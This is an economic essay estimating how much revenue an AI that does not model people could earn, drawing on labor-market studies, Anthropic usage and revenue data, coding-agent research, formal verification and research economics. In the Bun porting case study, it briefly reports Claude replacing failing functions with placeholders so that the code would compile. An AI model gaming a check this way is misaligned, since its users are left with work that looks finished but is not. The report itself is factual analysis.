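The Harvard economist David Deming measured how much occupations depend on dealing with other people in his 2017 paper *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*. He used O*NET, a US Department of Labor survey that asks a random sample of workers in each occupation what their jobs require. Its questions on social skills cover coordination (adjusting one's actions to what others do), negotiation, persuasion, and social perceptiveness (noticing how others react and understanding why). Deming averaged the answers for each occupation and converted the average into a percentile rank among the jobs Americans held in 1980.

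Negotiating or persuading well requires some idea of what other people want or believe, so the score is a reasonable first measure of how much an occupation relies on modeling people.

Deming explains why employers pay for social skill with a model of teamwork. A job consists of many tasks, and each worker is better at some than at others. Two workers can produce more if each specializes and they exchange the results, as countries do when they trade. But exchanging work takes time, because one worker has to explain the task and the other may misunderstand it and have to start again. In the model, social skill reduces the time lost this way.

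Each worker has a level of social skill between 0 and 1. Multiplying the two workers' levels gives S, the fraction of a task's value that survives the exchange. A second number, θ, measures how much the workers' relative strengths vary from task to task. The share of tasks that they don't exchange, because each is better off doing them alone, is

−ln(S) / θ

If S is 2/3 and θ is 1, the workers keep 41% of tasks to themselves. Raising S to 0.9 cuts that to 11%. If S stays at 2/3 but θ doubles, which makes each worker's strengths more pronounced, the share falls to 20%, because the gains from specializing now justify more misunderstandings.

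The model also predicts that social skill pays best in varied, unpredictable work, because workers who repeat one task all day have few tasks to trade with each other. O*NET data fit this prediction, since occupations that score high on routine tend to score low on social skill (a correlation of −0.68).

Deming's model is about human workers, but it suggests how an AI that does not model people could be less valuable even for technical work. A science-only AI would resemble a worker with great ability and very little social skill. Its customers would keep doing some tasks themselves that it could do better, because explaining those tasks would take more effort than the improvement was worth. This is close to Shah's point about missing information, and the loss would again be smallest for fully specified tasks.

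Between 1980 and 2012, occupations that scored above the median for social skill grew by 11.8 percentage points as a share of US employment. Occupations that also scored above the median for mathematics made up 7.2 points of that growth. Occupations high in mathematics but low in social skill, including many in science and engineering, shrank by 3.3 points.

Hourly wages in the mathematical, less social jobs rose by only about 5.9% over the 32 years, compared with about 26% in jobs that required both mathematical and social skills. A shortage of mathematicians and engineers should have raised their wages more than that.

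Deming then looked at individual workers, using two long-running surveys of young Americans to compare people who were 25 to 33 in the late 1980s and early 1990s with people who were that age between 2004 and 2012. Having social skills one standard deviation higher (a measure of how widely people vary) was associated with being 0.7 percentage points more likely to work full time in the earlier group and 3 points more likely in the later one. Among full-time workers, the associated wage gain rose from 2.0% to 3.7%.

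The wage gain from cognitive skill fell from 20.3% to 15.1%, but it was still about four times the gain from social skill. Some of the gap may come from poor measurement, because Deming measured cognitive skill with a military aptitude test but social skill only by how outgoing people said they were. Even so, these wages support only the claim that social skill was becoming more valuable and that the best-paid technical jobs increasingly required it, not that employers pay mainly for an understanding of people.

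The decline in technical jobs has since reversed. *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024) found that jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) rose from 6.5% of US employment in 2010 to nearly 10% in 2024. About 60% of the increase came from computer occupations such as software development. Management, business, education and health care jobs, which rely heavily on social skill, also kept growing. The growth in business and management was concentrated in jobs such as managing scientists and engineers, so some of it came from the growth of technical work.

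By contrast, the number of US retail sales workers fell by 850,000 between 2013 and 2023, and their share of employment dropped from 7.5% to 5.7%. Deming and colleagues think improvements in online retail are the likely cause, and mention that companies such as Amazon use AI to recommend products and set prices based on what each customer has browsed and bought. Software took over some of the human-facing work of serving customers by predicting what people would buy, which a science-only AI could not do.

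Deming argued in his earlier paper that social jobs had grown partly because computers were very poor at reading people and responding to them. That explanation is weaker now, because general assistants are much better at this than the software of 2017. If they can now do part of the work that resisted automation, a developer that gives up modeling people gives up a larger market than it would have in 2017.

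### Why occupation scores are only a rough guide

Deming's scores rank occupations against each other, so they can't show what share of work requires modeling people. He counted an occupation as social if it ranked above the 1980 median. About half of all employment in 1980 would have met that test even if hardly any job had required much persuasion.

The scores can overstate the need for human models because many tasks in social jobs don't require them. A nurse needs to understand frightened patients, but calculating a dose requires only the patient's weight and the drug's strength. Anthropic found something similar in 2026, when it linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to samples of their sessions for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use AI. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic suggests that managers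 use Claude mostly for other things, and many respondents named judgment and management as abilities that AI lacks.

The scores can also understate how much a job depends on understanding people. An engineer designing a door has to predict which way people will expect it to open, but O*NET would record little social skill in that task if the engineer never negotiated with anyone. Deming used the 1998 edition of the survey, so his scores describe how people worked then. He acknowledges that comparing employment across occupations misses changes within them, and he thinks all occupations have probably become less routine. If so, programmers and engineers may now spend more time working with others than their scores imply.

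These errors could easily change the answer. In a hypothetical economy of 50 managers and 50 engineers, the occupation scores might classify half of all work as human-facing. If the managers spent 60% of their hours on tasks that require human models and the engineers spent 30%, the true share would be 45%. If the figures were 80% and 50%, the true share would be 65%, but the occupation scores would be the same.

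Counting hours can also understate how much work depends on understanding people. An engineer might spend one hour finding out what a customer wants and 39 hours designing it, but if the engineer misunderstands the customer, all 40 hours may be wasted. An AI that did the design work perfectly would still need someone else to find out what the customer wants.

### What people use ChatGPT and Claude for

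Records of AI use avoid some of these problems because they show individual requests. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, studied the consumer version of ChatGPT from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. To protect users' privacy, they used an automated system to sort messages from a representative sample of conversations by topic.

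Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together accounted for nearly 80% of ChatGPT use, and computer programming for 4.2%. Writing was the most common use at work. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% of the total to more than 70%. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's economic value comes from supporting decisions, especially in knowledge-intensive jobs.

The nearly 80% includes some requests that a science-only AI could handle, because a request's topic does not show whether answering it requires a model of people. A question about the boiling point of acetone counts as seeking information, and a filtered system could answer it. A student's request for help with calculus may count as seeking practical guidance, and part of that help is mathematics. But advice and writing for other people probably make up a much larger share.

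The figures also end in July 2025, before much of the growth in AI agents that work for long periods without supervision, and they leave out businesses that build AI into their own products.

Claude's users are more technical than US workers overall. About 30% of the people in Anthropic's 2026 survey worked in computer and mathematical occupations, and Anthropic reports that those occupations account for a similar share of Claude use. They employ 4% of US workers.

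Anthropic's Economic Index reports match each conversation to a task from O*NET. In the January 2026 edition, it identified more than 3,000 work tasks on Claude.ai, its chat website. The 10 most common made up 24% of conversations, and most of the concentration was in coding. By February the top 10's share had fallen to 19%, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that the March edition drew on a million conversations and coding was still the most common use, at 35%.

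The fall happened partly because programmers were moving from the chat website to the application programming interface (API). Businesses use the API to connect their own software directly to Claude, and they usually pay for the amount of text the model reads and writes. Coding is the most common use there too, and Anthropic found that coding tasks were still moving from the chat website to automated work through the API. Data from the chat website therefore covers a shrinking share of the coding Claude does.

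For a later edition of the index, Anthropic sorted conversations in its chat product and in Cowork, an agent for office work, into more than 30 kinds of output. Explanations were the most common at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Grouped more broadly, conversational answers and written documents each made up about a third of the total, and code and other technical work about a sixth.

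That sixth is consistent with the earlier 35% because the later figure leaves out Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and classifies a conversation by its output instead of its task. If a programmer asked why a program had crashed and received an explanation, the output would not count as code.

Knowing what a conversation produced isn't enough to tell whether it required a model of people. Documents and reports were the most common product of work conversations, at 20%. A report on a bridge inspection might be almost entirely technical, while one recommending layoffs would not be, so any estimate of how much work requires modeling people depends heavily on what these documents contained. Email drafts, at 7%, are easier to classify because a good email depends on what its reader knows and how they might take it.

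### What customers pay for

A count of messages gives each one the same weight, even those from free accounts, which earn the developer nothing. A subscriber pays the same monthly fee for 10 messages as for 100, while a business that uses the API pays for each request its software sends. A use that is rare among messages can therefore be a large source of income.

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October, before selling shares to the public. According to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an account of the filing by the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Usage-based charges brought in $13.06 billion, or 80%, and subscriptions brought in $3.22 billion. Because the subscriptions included company plans as well as individual ones, people who pay for Claude themselves supplied less than a fifth of the revenue.

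This division shows how customers pay, not what they use Claude for. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) explains that businesses build their own tools on Anthropic's platform, such as a retailer's customer service bot and an advertising company's campaign assistant. Usage charges for those tools would be revenue from human-facing work, while charges for a coding agent would not be, or at least not as obviously.

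Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) gives the clearest figure for a single product. In February 2026, Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year, about 18% of Anthropic's $14 billion annual rate. Claude Code's revenue had more than doubled since the start of the year.

Coding's true share was probably higher, because Claude Code revenue excludes what other companies pay Anthropic to run their programming tools on Claude. People also use Claude Code for work other than programming, which partly offsets this undercount. Anthropic found some of them using it to write blog posts.

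Spending per user also suggests that coding is worth a great deal. In the third quarter of 2026, employees with a Claude Enterprise account who did not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average, Rijo reports. The heaviest 5% of Enterprise users with Claude Code spent about 20 times as much, according to 华尔街见闻. In a company with 95 employees of the first kind and five of the second, the five would account for slightly more than half of the bill (100 units of spending against 95), but a survey that counted employees would find that 95% of them did not use Claude Code.

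Coding costs customers more because it uses more computation, which Anthropic measures in tokens. Among work conversations in chat and Cowork, those spent building an app used more than three times the median number of tokens, while a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median. Anthropic also found that 54% of Claude Code sessions ran on Opus, one of its most capable and expensive models, compared with 10% of chat and Cowork conversations.

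These figures allow a rough estimate of coding's share of usage charges. If 35% of conversations involved code, and each used twice as many tokens as the others, code would account for 52% of all tokens (70 out of 135). At three times as many, it would account for 62%. Neither estimate measures revenue, because prices differ between models and subscribers do not pay by the token. But given these estimates, half is a more believable figure for Anthropic than 4.2%. They also show why ChatGPT's message counts are a poor guide to what businesses will pay for.

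Anthropic is probably not typical. In February, Axios wrote that it had concentrated on business customers because they would pay more than consumers, and that investors saw OpenAI as a more general consumer company. A developer with more income from consumers would probably earn less from coding.

### An estimate of addressable revenue

No company publishes how much of its revenue a science-only AI could earn, but it is possible to estimate this from the share of revenue that comes from software, s, and the share of the remaining revenue that comes from other technical work, t. The addressable share is

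s + (1 − s)t

if a science-only AI can sell software, and (1 − s)t if it can't.

For Anthropic, a low value for s is 18%, which was Claude Code's share of revenue in February. A high value is 50%, in line with the token estimate.

There is no direct evidence for t, so this estimate uses employment shares. STEM jobs make up nearly 10% of US employment, including 4% in computer and mathematical occupations, which leaves about 6% for other scientists, engineers and technicians. If spending on AI outside software were spread evenly over all other jobs, t would be about 6%.

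That figure may be too low, since chemists have more use for a chatbot than cleaners and truck drivers do. Deming and colleagues put professional occupations, which include managers, lawyers, teachers and doctors, at about 45% of employment. Excluding the 4 points in computing leaves 41, of which scientists and engineers make up about 6. If professionals did all the spending, t would be about 15%.

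For the filtered version, these values give an addressable share of 3% to 12% without software and 23% to 58% with it. The strict version would earn much less because it cannot hold a conversation, and nearly everyone who now pays for Claude gives it instructions in ordinary language. It also could not learn programming from human-written code, because the names and comments reveal what the programmers were thinking. It would have to learn from formal specifications and machine-generated programs. Suppose it could earn a tenth of what the filtered version could, though this fraction is a guess that no usage data support.

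*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. Applying the shares to that total gives the following amounts.

| Version | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 3–12% ($2–8 billion a year) | 23–58% ($15–39 billion a year) |
| Strict | 0.3–1.2% ($0.2–0.8 billion a year) | 2.3–5.8% ($1.5–3.9 billion a year) |

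The result depends far more on software than on anything else in the calculation. If software is counted, the filtered version might be able to serve more than half of Anthropic's present market, and the premise that most of AI's value is human-facing would be wrong for at least one leading company. The premise looks right if software is excluded. Whether software should be counted depends on whether an AI can write it without modeling the people who will use it.

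The figure for other technical work could be too low, because research can require a lot of computation and Anthropic found that conversations about better-paid occupations' tasks tend to use more tokens. If scientists and engineers outside software spent three times as much on AI per person as other professionals, t would rise to about 34%, and the filtered version's share without software would be between 17% and 28%. That would be a substantial business, but general assistants would still receive at least 70% of the revenue.

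The estimates are generous in other respects. They count everything that scientists and engineers spend on AI, including what they spend on help with emails, grant applications and presentations. They also count revenue that a science-only AI could earn only if customers chose it over a general assistant that does the same technical work. The amounts in the table are therefore best treated as upper limits on what a developer could earn from Anthropic's present customers under each set of assumptions.

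A science-only AI could earn more than these figures suggest, because present revenue leaves out products that hardly anyone buys from a general assistant today. This matters most for the strict version. Customers who have never paid for Claude might buy a model that predicts how a new alloy will behave. The developer's income from that model would depend on the alloy's value and on how much of that value the developer could collect, neither of which appears in records of chatbot use.

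The shares will also change as more people use AI. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 4% of US jobs but around 30% of Claude use, and Anthropic says its early users were highly technical while its newest users bring lower-paid work. If AI spending came to resemble employment, the share that science-only AI could serve, including software, would fall toward the STEM share of jobs, nearly 10%.

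The filtered version's addressable revenue could grow even if its share of total spending shrank. If total spending grew fivefold while that share fell from 40% to 10%, its addressable revenue would rise by a quarter. But the market for general assistants would grow much faster, from 60% of the original total to 450% of it. It would be easier to cover the filtered version's costs, but investors would have even more reason to prefer a general assistant.

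## Whether commercial software can be written without modeling users

Some coding, such as making a sorting routine run faster, requires almost no knowledge of people. Other coding, such as deciding what a shop's checkout page should ask for, is mostly guessing about people. The size of a science-only AI's software market therefore depends on how often customers can state exactly what they want. The estimate of addressable revenue, which depends mostly on software, doesn't account for this because it treats coding as one kind of work that such an AI either can or can't sell.

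### What each stage of a project requires

Suppose the owner of a hair salon chain wants an app that lets customers book appointments. Someone has to understand people at every stage of the project, though at some stages only briefly.

| Stage | What requires a human model | Who could supply it instead |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what users need | Nearly everything, since customers may not know what they want until they see it | Designers who interview customers |
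| Specification | Choosing the rules, such as how late a customer may cancel | The owner, or an analyst |
| Architecture | Predicting which teams will look after each part | A software architect who decides where one part ends and the next begins |
| Coding | Filling any gap in the specification | Whoever wrote the specification |
| Testing | Deciding which results are correct, but not running the tests | Testers and trial users |
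| Review | Judging whether the app does what the owner meant | The owner, or another programmer |
| Maintenance | Interpreting complaints and deciding what to change | Support staff who turn each complaint into a test that the app fails |

A filtered system could do much of the work from architecture onward if people handled the first two stages and stayed available for questions. The customer would then have to pay both those people and the AI's developer.

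Coding itself takes up a small part of a programmer's week. In *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked 484 Microsoft developers how they had spent their last five working days. Communication and meetings took about 12% of their time, coding 11%, debugging 9%, system design 6% and code review 5%, with the rest spread over 11 other activities. Only 8% of the developers invited completed the survey, and a security campaign at Microsoft may have made the week atypical. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites surveys that put active coding at 11% to 16% of working time, but the figure passes 60% if coding includes related work such as debugging.

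AI is making coding an even smaller part of software projects. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 82% of participants reported spending less time writing code, and reviewing was the only one of six development tasks that took more time on average. In interviews with 20 people who build AI agents for software engineering, *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) found that their work on requirements, coordination and framing the problem had largely stayed the same. One of them said, "Writing code isn't the slow bit, it never was." As code gets cheaper to write, a larger share of a project's cost comes from stages where a general assistant can help and a science-only AI mostly can't.

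Many of the failures also come from misunderstanding what someone wants. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. The agent had misread the developer's intention in 27% of these episodes and written faulty code in 18%. In 44% of the misreadings, the developer had left something important out of the request. One agent, for example, took a request for pagination to mean a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls, when the developer wanted separate pages.

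The most common problem, in 38% of episodes, was that the agent broke an explicit instruction, so understanding the request was not always enough. All these agents used language models trained on human writing, so a science-only AI might misread people more often. The study covers only what developers wanted from the agent, and a developer can be wrong about what the app's users want.

### Conway's law

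The way people work together affects even software architecture, a stage that looks purely technical. Conway (1968), in *How Do Committees Invent?*, argued that any organization that designs a system will produce a design whose structure copies the organization's lines of communication. The Harvard Business Review had rejected the paper because, as Conway recalls, its editors thought he had not proved his thesis. The idea became known as "Conway's law" after Fred Brooks called it that in *The Mythical Man-Month*.

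Conway's law follows from how people divide up a program. When two parts exchange data, the people who write them have to talk to each other to agree on a format. If the salon chain's booking and payments teams rarely speak, they will probably build separate systems with a thin connection between them, and a customer who cancels an appointment may have to request the refund separately. Conway adds that every team has some designs it cannot pursue effectively because the necessary communication paths do not exist.

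If a single AI wrote both systems, it could ignore the division between the teams. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) argues that many conventions of software design exist because human attention is scarce. For example, programmers divide a program into modules so that a person can change one without accidentally breaking another. An AI that can consider more of the program at once may need fewer modules.

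The salon chain would still need people to run the finished app. If the AI merged booking and payments into one system, the booking and payments teams might both fail to take responsibility for it. An AI that does not model people would be unlikely to foresee this, so a software architect would have to tell it which parts to keep separate.

### Porting Bun and building a booking app

Porting an existing program to another programming language requires very few new decisions about users. Bun is a set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript programs, and developers download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been making Bun crash. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5 converted 535,496 lines of code in 11 days for about $165,000.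 Sumner, who works for Anthropic, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

Sumner first spent three hours working out with Claude how to express each common Zig pattern in Rust, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation, two more looked for mistakes and a fourth made the corrections. Up to 64 copies worked at once. They fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, then kept correcting the program until it passed Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. Those tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked on both the Zig and Rust versions.

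The old program and its tests already contained five years of decisions about how Bun should behave, so Claude did not have to guess what users wanted. The port from Zig to Rust introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed, and most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, an update was part of a check that Zig always ran but Rust left out of the released program, so the update never happened. Understanding people better would not have helped Claude avoid that mistake.

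Coordinating the copies of Claude did not require much social understanding either. Early on, some copies ran commands that disrupted the others' work, so Sumner banned those commands and divided the copies among four working folders.

Even so, Claude sometimes needed to know what people meant. When Sumner asked it to get every part of the program to compile, it replaced some of the failing functions with placeholders. In another case, a test gave Bun a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error message instead of a crash. The Rust version used memory more efficiently and read the file successfully, so it failed the test. To fix this sensibly, a programmer has to realize that the test was there to prevent crashes, not to make sure the error message appeared.

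The booking app has no earlier version to copy. If the owner asks only for "an app for booking haircuts", the AI has to decide whether customers need an account, whether they can choose a stylist and what happens if they arrive late. In Shah's terms, the request contains very little of the information needed. A general assistant can answer most of these questions from what it knows about salons and their customers. Anthropic found that Claude has little freedom to decide for itself when it translates or calculates, and much more when it builds apps and websites.

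A science-only AI writing a booking app for a salon could ask the owner about each decision, but it would first have to know which decisions matter to people. Designers could write a standard questionnaire for booking apps that would work well for salons with ordinary needs. An unusual business or a new kind of product would need its own designer.

### Formal specifications as a substitute for understanding users

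A formal specification states in mathematical language what a program must do. Software can then check a proof that the program meets the specification for every permitted input, whereas ordinary tests try only some inputs. For the salon app, one rule might be that any two bookings a and b with the same stylist must satisfy

end(a) ≤ start(b) or end(b) ≤ start(a)

This rule prevents double bookings. But an app that refused every booking would also satisfy it, so the specification also needs a rule requiring the app to accept any request for a free slot. Even then, the specification would leave out cancellations, reminders and everything else the owner forgot to mention.

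With a good specification, AI can already write many small programs and prove them correct. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models specifications in three languages designed for such proofs. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Adding descriptions in ordinary English to one set of tasks did not significantly improve the results. This suggests that a system with a formal specification gains little from being told the purpose in words, which is encouraging for a science-only AI. However, the tasks were small, and most had solutions of under 100 lines.

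AI has since become better at writing proofs. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), researchers asked Claude Code to prove whole statements about programs, including programs that do several things at once. It did better than systems designed specifically for such proofs. People had previously written these proofs by hand at great expense.

Specifications are now the harder part. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 problems that users had reported in open-source Python projects. Working from the reports alone, the model wrote fixes that passed the projects' tests in 85.0% of cases. Only 58.2% of its fixes also survived a search for inputs on which they behaved differently from the known correct fix.

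Claude's success rate on the tests rose to about 95% when it was given a correct formal specification, but did not improve when it had to write its own. In a separate trial, only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit. Most of those that failed covered only part of the required behavior, as the double-booking rule does.

Ma and colleagues could supply correct specifications because they already had the correct fixes and their tests, neither of which the developer of a new app has. Ma and colleagues also point out that nothing can guarantee that a formal specification matches what someone meant by an informal request. Proof can therefore replace the AI's understanding of users only after a person has used their own understanding of users to write the specification.

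Writing formal specifications takes a lot of skilled work. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, had experts write them for 164 short programming exercises, which took several person-weeks. If "several" means four 40-hour weeks, each exercise took about an hour. At that rate, a program with 5,000 equally simple functions would take one expert about two and a half years. The best of the six AI models they tested, all released by the end of 2025, wrote acceptable specifications for 28% of the exercises, although some of the failures may have come from weak proofs instead of bad specifications.

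For some software, this effort is worthwhile. According to *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), experts spent four person-years verifying the system that Amazon's cloud business uses to decide who may access what. A mistake there could expose many companies' data, which is far more serious than the missed haircut that a mistake in the salon app might cause. Formal specifications are also worthwhile when a short statement can govern a lot of code. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* describes a scenario in which engineers review a 25-line specification instead of 5,000 lines of code. Encryption and data compression might fit that pattern, but an app's layout and wording probably would not. For compression, a short specification can require that unpacking a compressed file return the original.

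### What computer code reveals about people

Code is also a problem as training data, because it contains traces of what programmers thought. In a piece of Bun's code that Sumner reproduces, a programmer commented that TypeScript permits certain name clashes, "presumably" because of how programmers use imports. This is a guess about why other people designed a language as they did, and Claude copied the comment into the Rust version.

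Some of the material about people is much more explicit. Tang and colleagues collected 14,789 of their sessions by searching the code-sharing site GitHub for chat histories that a logging tool had saved in project folders. A developer who trained an AI on everything in those folders would be training it on transcripts of programmers explaining what they had really meant. Public projects also have discussion threads in which users complain and programmers argue about what to do.

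The developer of a filtered version could leave out the transcripts and threads and use software to delete the comments. It could even replace every descriptive name with a meaningless one without breaking the programs. But the programs' behavior would still reveal something about people. An app that waits 30 days before permanently deleting an account is evidence that people change their minds. If Conway is right, even the way a program is divided into parts reveals something about the organization that built it.

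Removing more of this material would probably make the system safer but harder to use. Customers describe bugs in ordinary language, and an AI that had never seen a bug report would have difficulty connecting a complaint to the code that caused it. The developer would have to decide how much human information to accept to make a product that programmers would buy, and no experiment has yet measured that trade-off.

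The strict version cannot use human-written code, and there is little to replace it. Bursuc and colleagues assembled 12,504 formal specifications, by far the largest collection of its kind but tiny compared with the amount of ordinary code. Many of the specifications started as programming exercises or documentation that people had written for other people. Scarce data already seems to hold AI back in this area, since Bursuc and colleagues attribute the lower success rate in Verus partly to the language being newer and offering less material to learn from.

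A developer could generate unlimited programs at random and keep those with valid proofs. Most would do nothing that anyone wanted, and choosing the useful ones would bring human preferences back into the data. A general assistant could write more realistic examples, as one did for *SWE-Proof*, but these might pass on some of what the assistant had learned about people.

### How much coding revenue is left

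The earlier estimate of addressable revenue can take account of all this with one more number. Let f be the share of coding revenue that comes from work with a sufficiently complete specification, whether that is an old program, a set of tests or a list of formal rules. The filtered version's addressable share is then

fs + (1 − s)t

where s is still software's share of revenue and t is the technical share of the rest. Nobody has measured f. With the same values of s and t as before, an f of 25% gives an addressable share of 9% to 20%, or about $6 billion to $13 billion a year at Anthropic's recent revenue. An f of 75% gives 18% to 45%, or $12 billion to $30 billion.

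The lower figure looks closer to how people use coding agents today. Tang and colleagues write that developers rarely give a complete specification at the start and instead refine their requests as they see the results, although a project's existing code supplies part of what is missing. The earlier guess that the strict version could earn a tenth as much as the filtered version now looks too high, because the strict version may not have enough data to learn to program well.

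Cheap AI coding could also create well-specified work that nobody used to pay for. Sumner says he would never have ported Bun without Claude, because his team could not have spent a year on a change that users would not see. Many companies would like to move old programs to a newer language, and each old program is a working example of what its replacement should do.

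## What automating research is worth compared with automating other work

The estimates of addressable revenue start from what customers pay for today, but Hubinger's case for STEM AI depends on the possibility that new discoveries will be worth more than everything else AI does. Erdil and Barnett made the main economic argument against this in their 2025 essay for Epoch AI. They think research contributes less to growth than people in the AI industry assume, and that AI will take over much ordinary work before it can do a researcher's whole job.

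The argument covers both what research is worth to society and what a company can earn by automating it. These amounts can differ greatly, so they need separate estimates.

### Research's share of economic growth

An hour of work can produce more because workers have more machines and buildings to use, which economists call capital deepening. It can also produce more because somebody has found a better way to use the existing workers and machines. Total factor productivity (TFP) measures this second kind of improvement, which includes many inventions.

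US output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Growth in capital per hour of work accounted for around half of that, and total factor productivity grew by about 0.8% a year. Erdil and Barnett cite an official estimate that privately funded research and development (R&D) contributed 0.2 percentage points a year. Public money pays for about a quarter of US R&D but probably has larger spillovers, and they cite a study estimating that it contributed roughly another 0.2 points. All research therefore contributed about 0.4 points, or a fifth of the growth in output per hour.

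Over those 34 years, growth of 1.9% a year raised output per hour by about 90%, whereas growth of 0.4% a year would have raised it by about 15%. Erdil and Barnett attribute much of the difference to better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

The US invests about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private R&D, roughly the same ratio as their contributions to growth.

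### Doubling research and doubling labor

Erdil and Barnett also compare the output elasticities of labor and R&D. The output elasticity of an input is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. They put labor's elasticity at about 0.6 in the US and think it is probably about five times that of R&D, which implies about 0.12 for R&D. Doubling an input with elasticity e while everything else stays the same multiplies output by 2ᵉ.

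If AI systems doubled the effective amount of labor in the economy, output would rise by about 52% (2⁰·⁶ ≈ 1.52). If they doubled only the amount of research, output would eventually rise by about 9% (2⁰·¹² ≈ 1.09).

Erdil and Barnett test their conclusion against a much higher estimate for research. The 2020 paper "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues assumes that research drives all TFP growth. Its parameters imply an elasticity of output with respect to research of about 0.3. Doubling research would then raise output by about 23%, still less than half the gain from doubling labor.

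But doubling all labor takes far more AI than doubling research labor. By Erdil and Barnett's figures, the US spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor. If labor in general has five times the elasticity, an extra dollar spent on researchers raises output about four times as much as an extra dollar spread across all workers. With the elasticity from Bloom's paper, it raises output 10 times as much. These ratios are rough because research also needs laboratories and equipment.

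The better use of AI therefore depends on how much of it there is. If the world had only enough computing power for a few AI workers, it might gain most by putting them all into research, but if there were enough of them to do every job, using them that way would be worth more.

### The return to society on research spending

Other economists have estimated very high returns to research. Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, imagine that the US stops all research for one year and then resumes exactly the same projects. It saves a year's research spending, about 2.7% of GDP. But it reaches every later level of productivity a year late, so it is about 1.8% poorer in every following year. The benefit from each dollar of research is

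(g / r) / (x / y)

where g is the growth that research causes, r is the discount rate (how much less a dollar is worth if it arrives a year later) and x/y is research spending as a share of GDP. With a discount rate of 5%, the answer is about $13. Jones and Summers put it at over $10, and calculate that research pays society a return of 67% a year.

Most of the apparent conflict between Jones and Summers's account and Erdil and Barnett's comes from the value of g, the growth credited to research. Jones and Summers start by crediting research with all long-run growth in income per person. In the theory they use, each additional machine adds less than the one before, so capital deepening would eventually stop raising incomes without new inventions. Erdil and Barnett treat capital deepening as a separate cause of growth.

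If g is only 0.4%, as Erdil and Barnett estimate, the same formula still gives a benefit of about $3 per dollar and a return of about 15% a year. Research can be an excellent investment even if it causes only a small share of growth, because the country spends so little on it.

Jones and Summers note that their first figure may be too high because discoveries take time to spread, companies have to buy new equipment to use them, and some improvements come from starting businesses or from practice rather than formal research. But the figure may also be too low because it leaves out benefits to other countries and much of the value of better health. ITIF, a US think tank that studies innovation policy, puts the range at about $4 to $20 in benefits per dollar spent on research (ITIF 2020).

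Health matters particularly for Hubinger's argument because cures for major illnesses were one of his main examples. A drug that gave retired people five more healthy years might add little to GDP, but they would value those years highly.

All these figures are averages for the research people do now. AI could multiply the amount of research many times over, and the extra projects would probably be worth less on average, because more teams would duplicate each other's work and the easiest discoveries would be made first. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker, used Jones and Summers's method to estimate the value of additional research spending. It concluded that some ways of speeding up innovation were probably worth funding, but remained fairly skeptical that faster innovation should be society's main priority.

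### How much of a researcher's job AI could do

The elasticities show what more research would be worth, but not whether AI could do it. Erdil and Barnett examined the 14 tasks O*NET lists for medical scientists and guessed which an AI could do through abstract reasoning alone. They counted any purely linguistic, logical or mathematical work, including writing, as reasoning. O*NET also scores each task by its importance to the job.

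| Importance | Task | Reasoning alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | Follow safety procedures for toxic materials | No |
| 91 | Evaluate the effects of drugs, gases, pesticides, parasites and microorganisms | No |
| 87 | Plan and direct studies of diseases and treatments | No |
| 87 | Prepare and analyze organ, tissue and cell samples | No |
| 82 | Standardize drug doses, immunization methods and manufacturing procedures | Yes |
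| 78 | Develop medical methods and instruments, analyze data and present findings | No |
| 78 | Teach medicine and laboratory procedures | Yes |
| 77 | Study human and animal health | No |
| 75 | Write and publish journal articles | Yes |
| 75 | Write grant applications | Yes |
| 73 | Investigate the causes and spread of diseases | No |
| 70 | Use equipment such as electron microscopes | No |
| 67 | Confer with health departments and industry about safety standards and public health | Yes |
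| 60 | Advise doctors, educators and other researchers | Yes |

Only six of the 14 tasks pass, and only one of those is among the five most important. Erdil and Barnett got a similar result when they had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, classify the tasks of 12 research occupations. They conclude that an AI able to do a researcher's whole job could already do most other jobs, and that companies will therefore automate much of the general workforce first.

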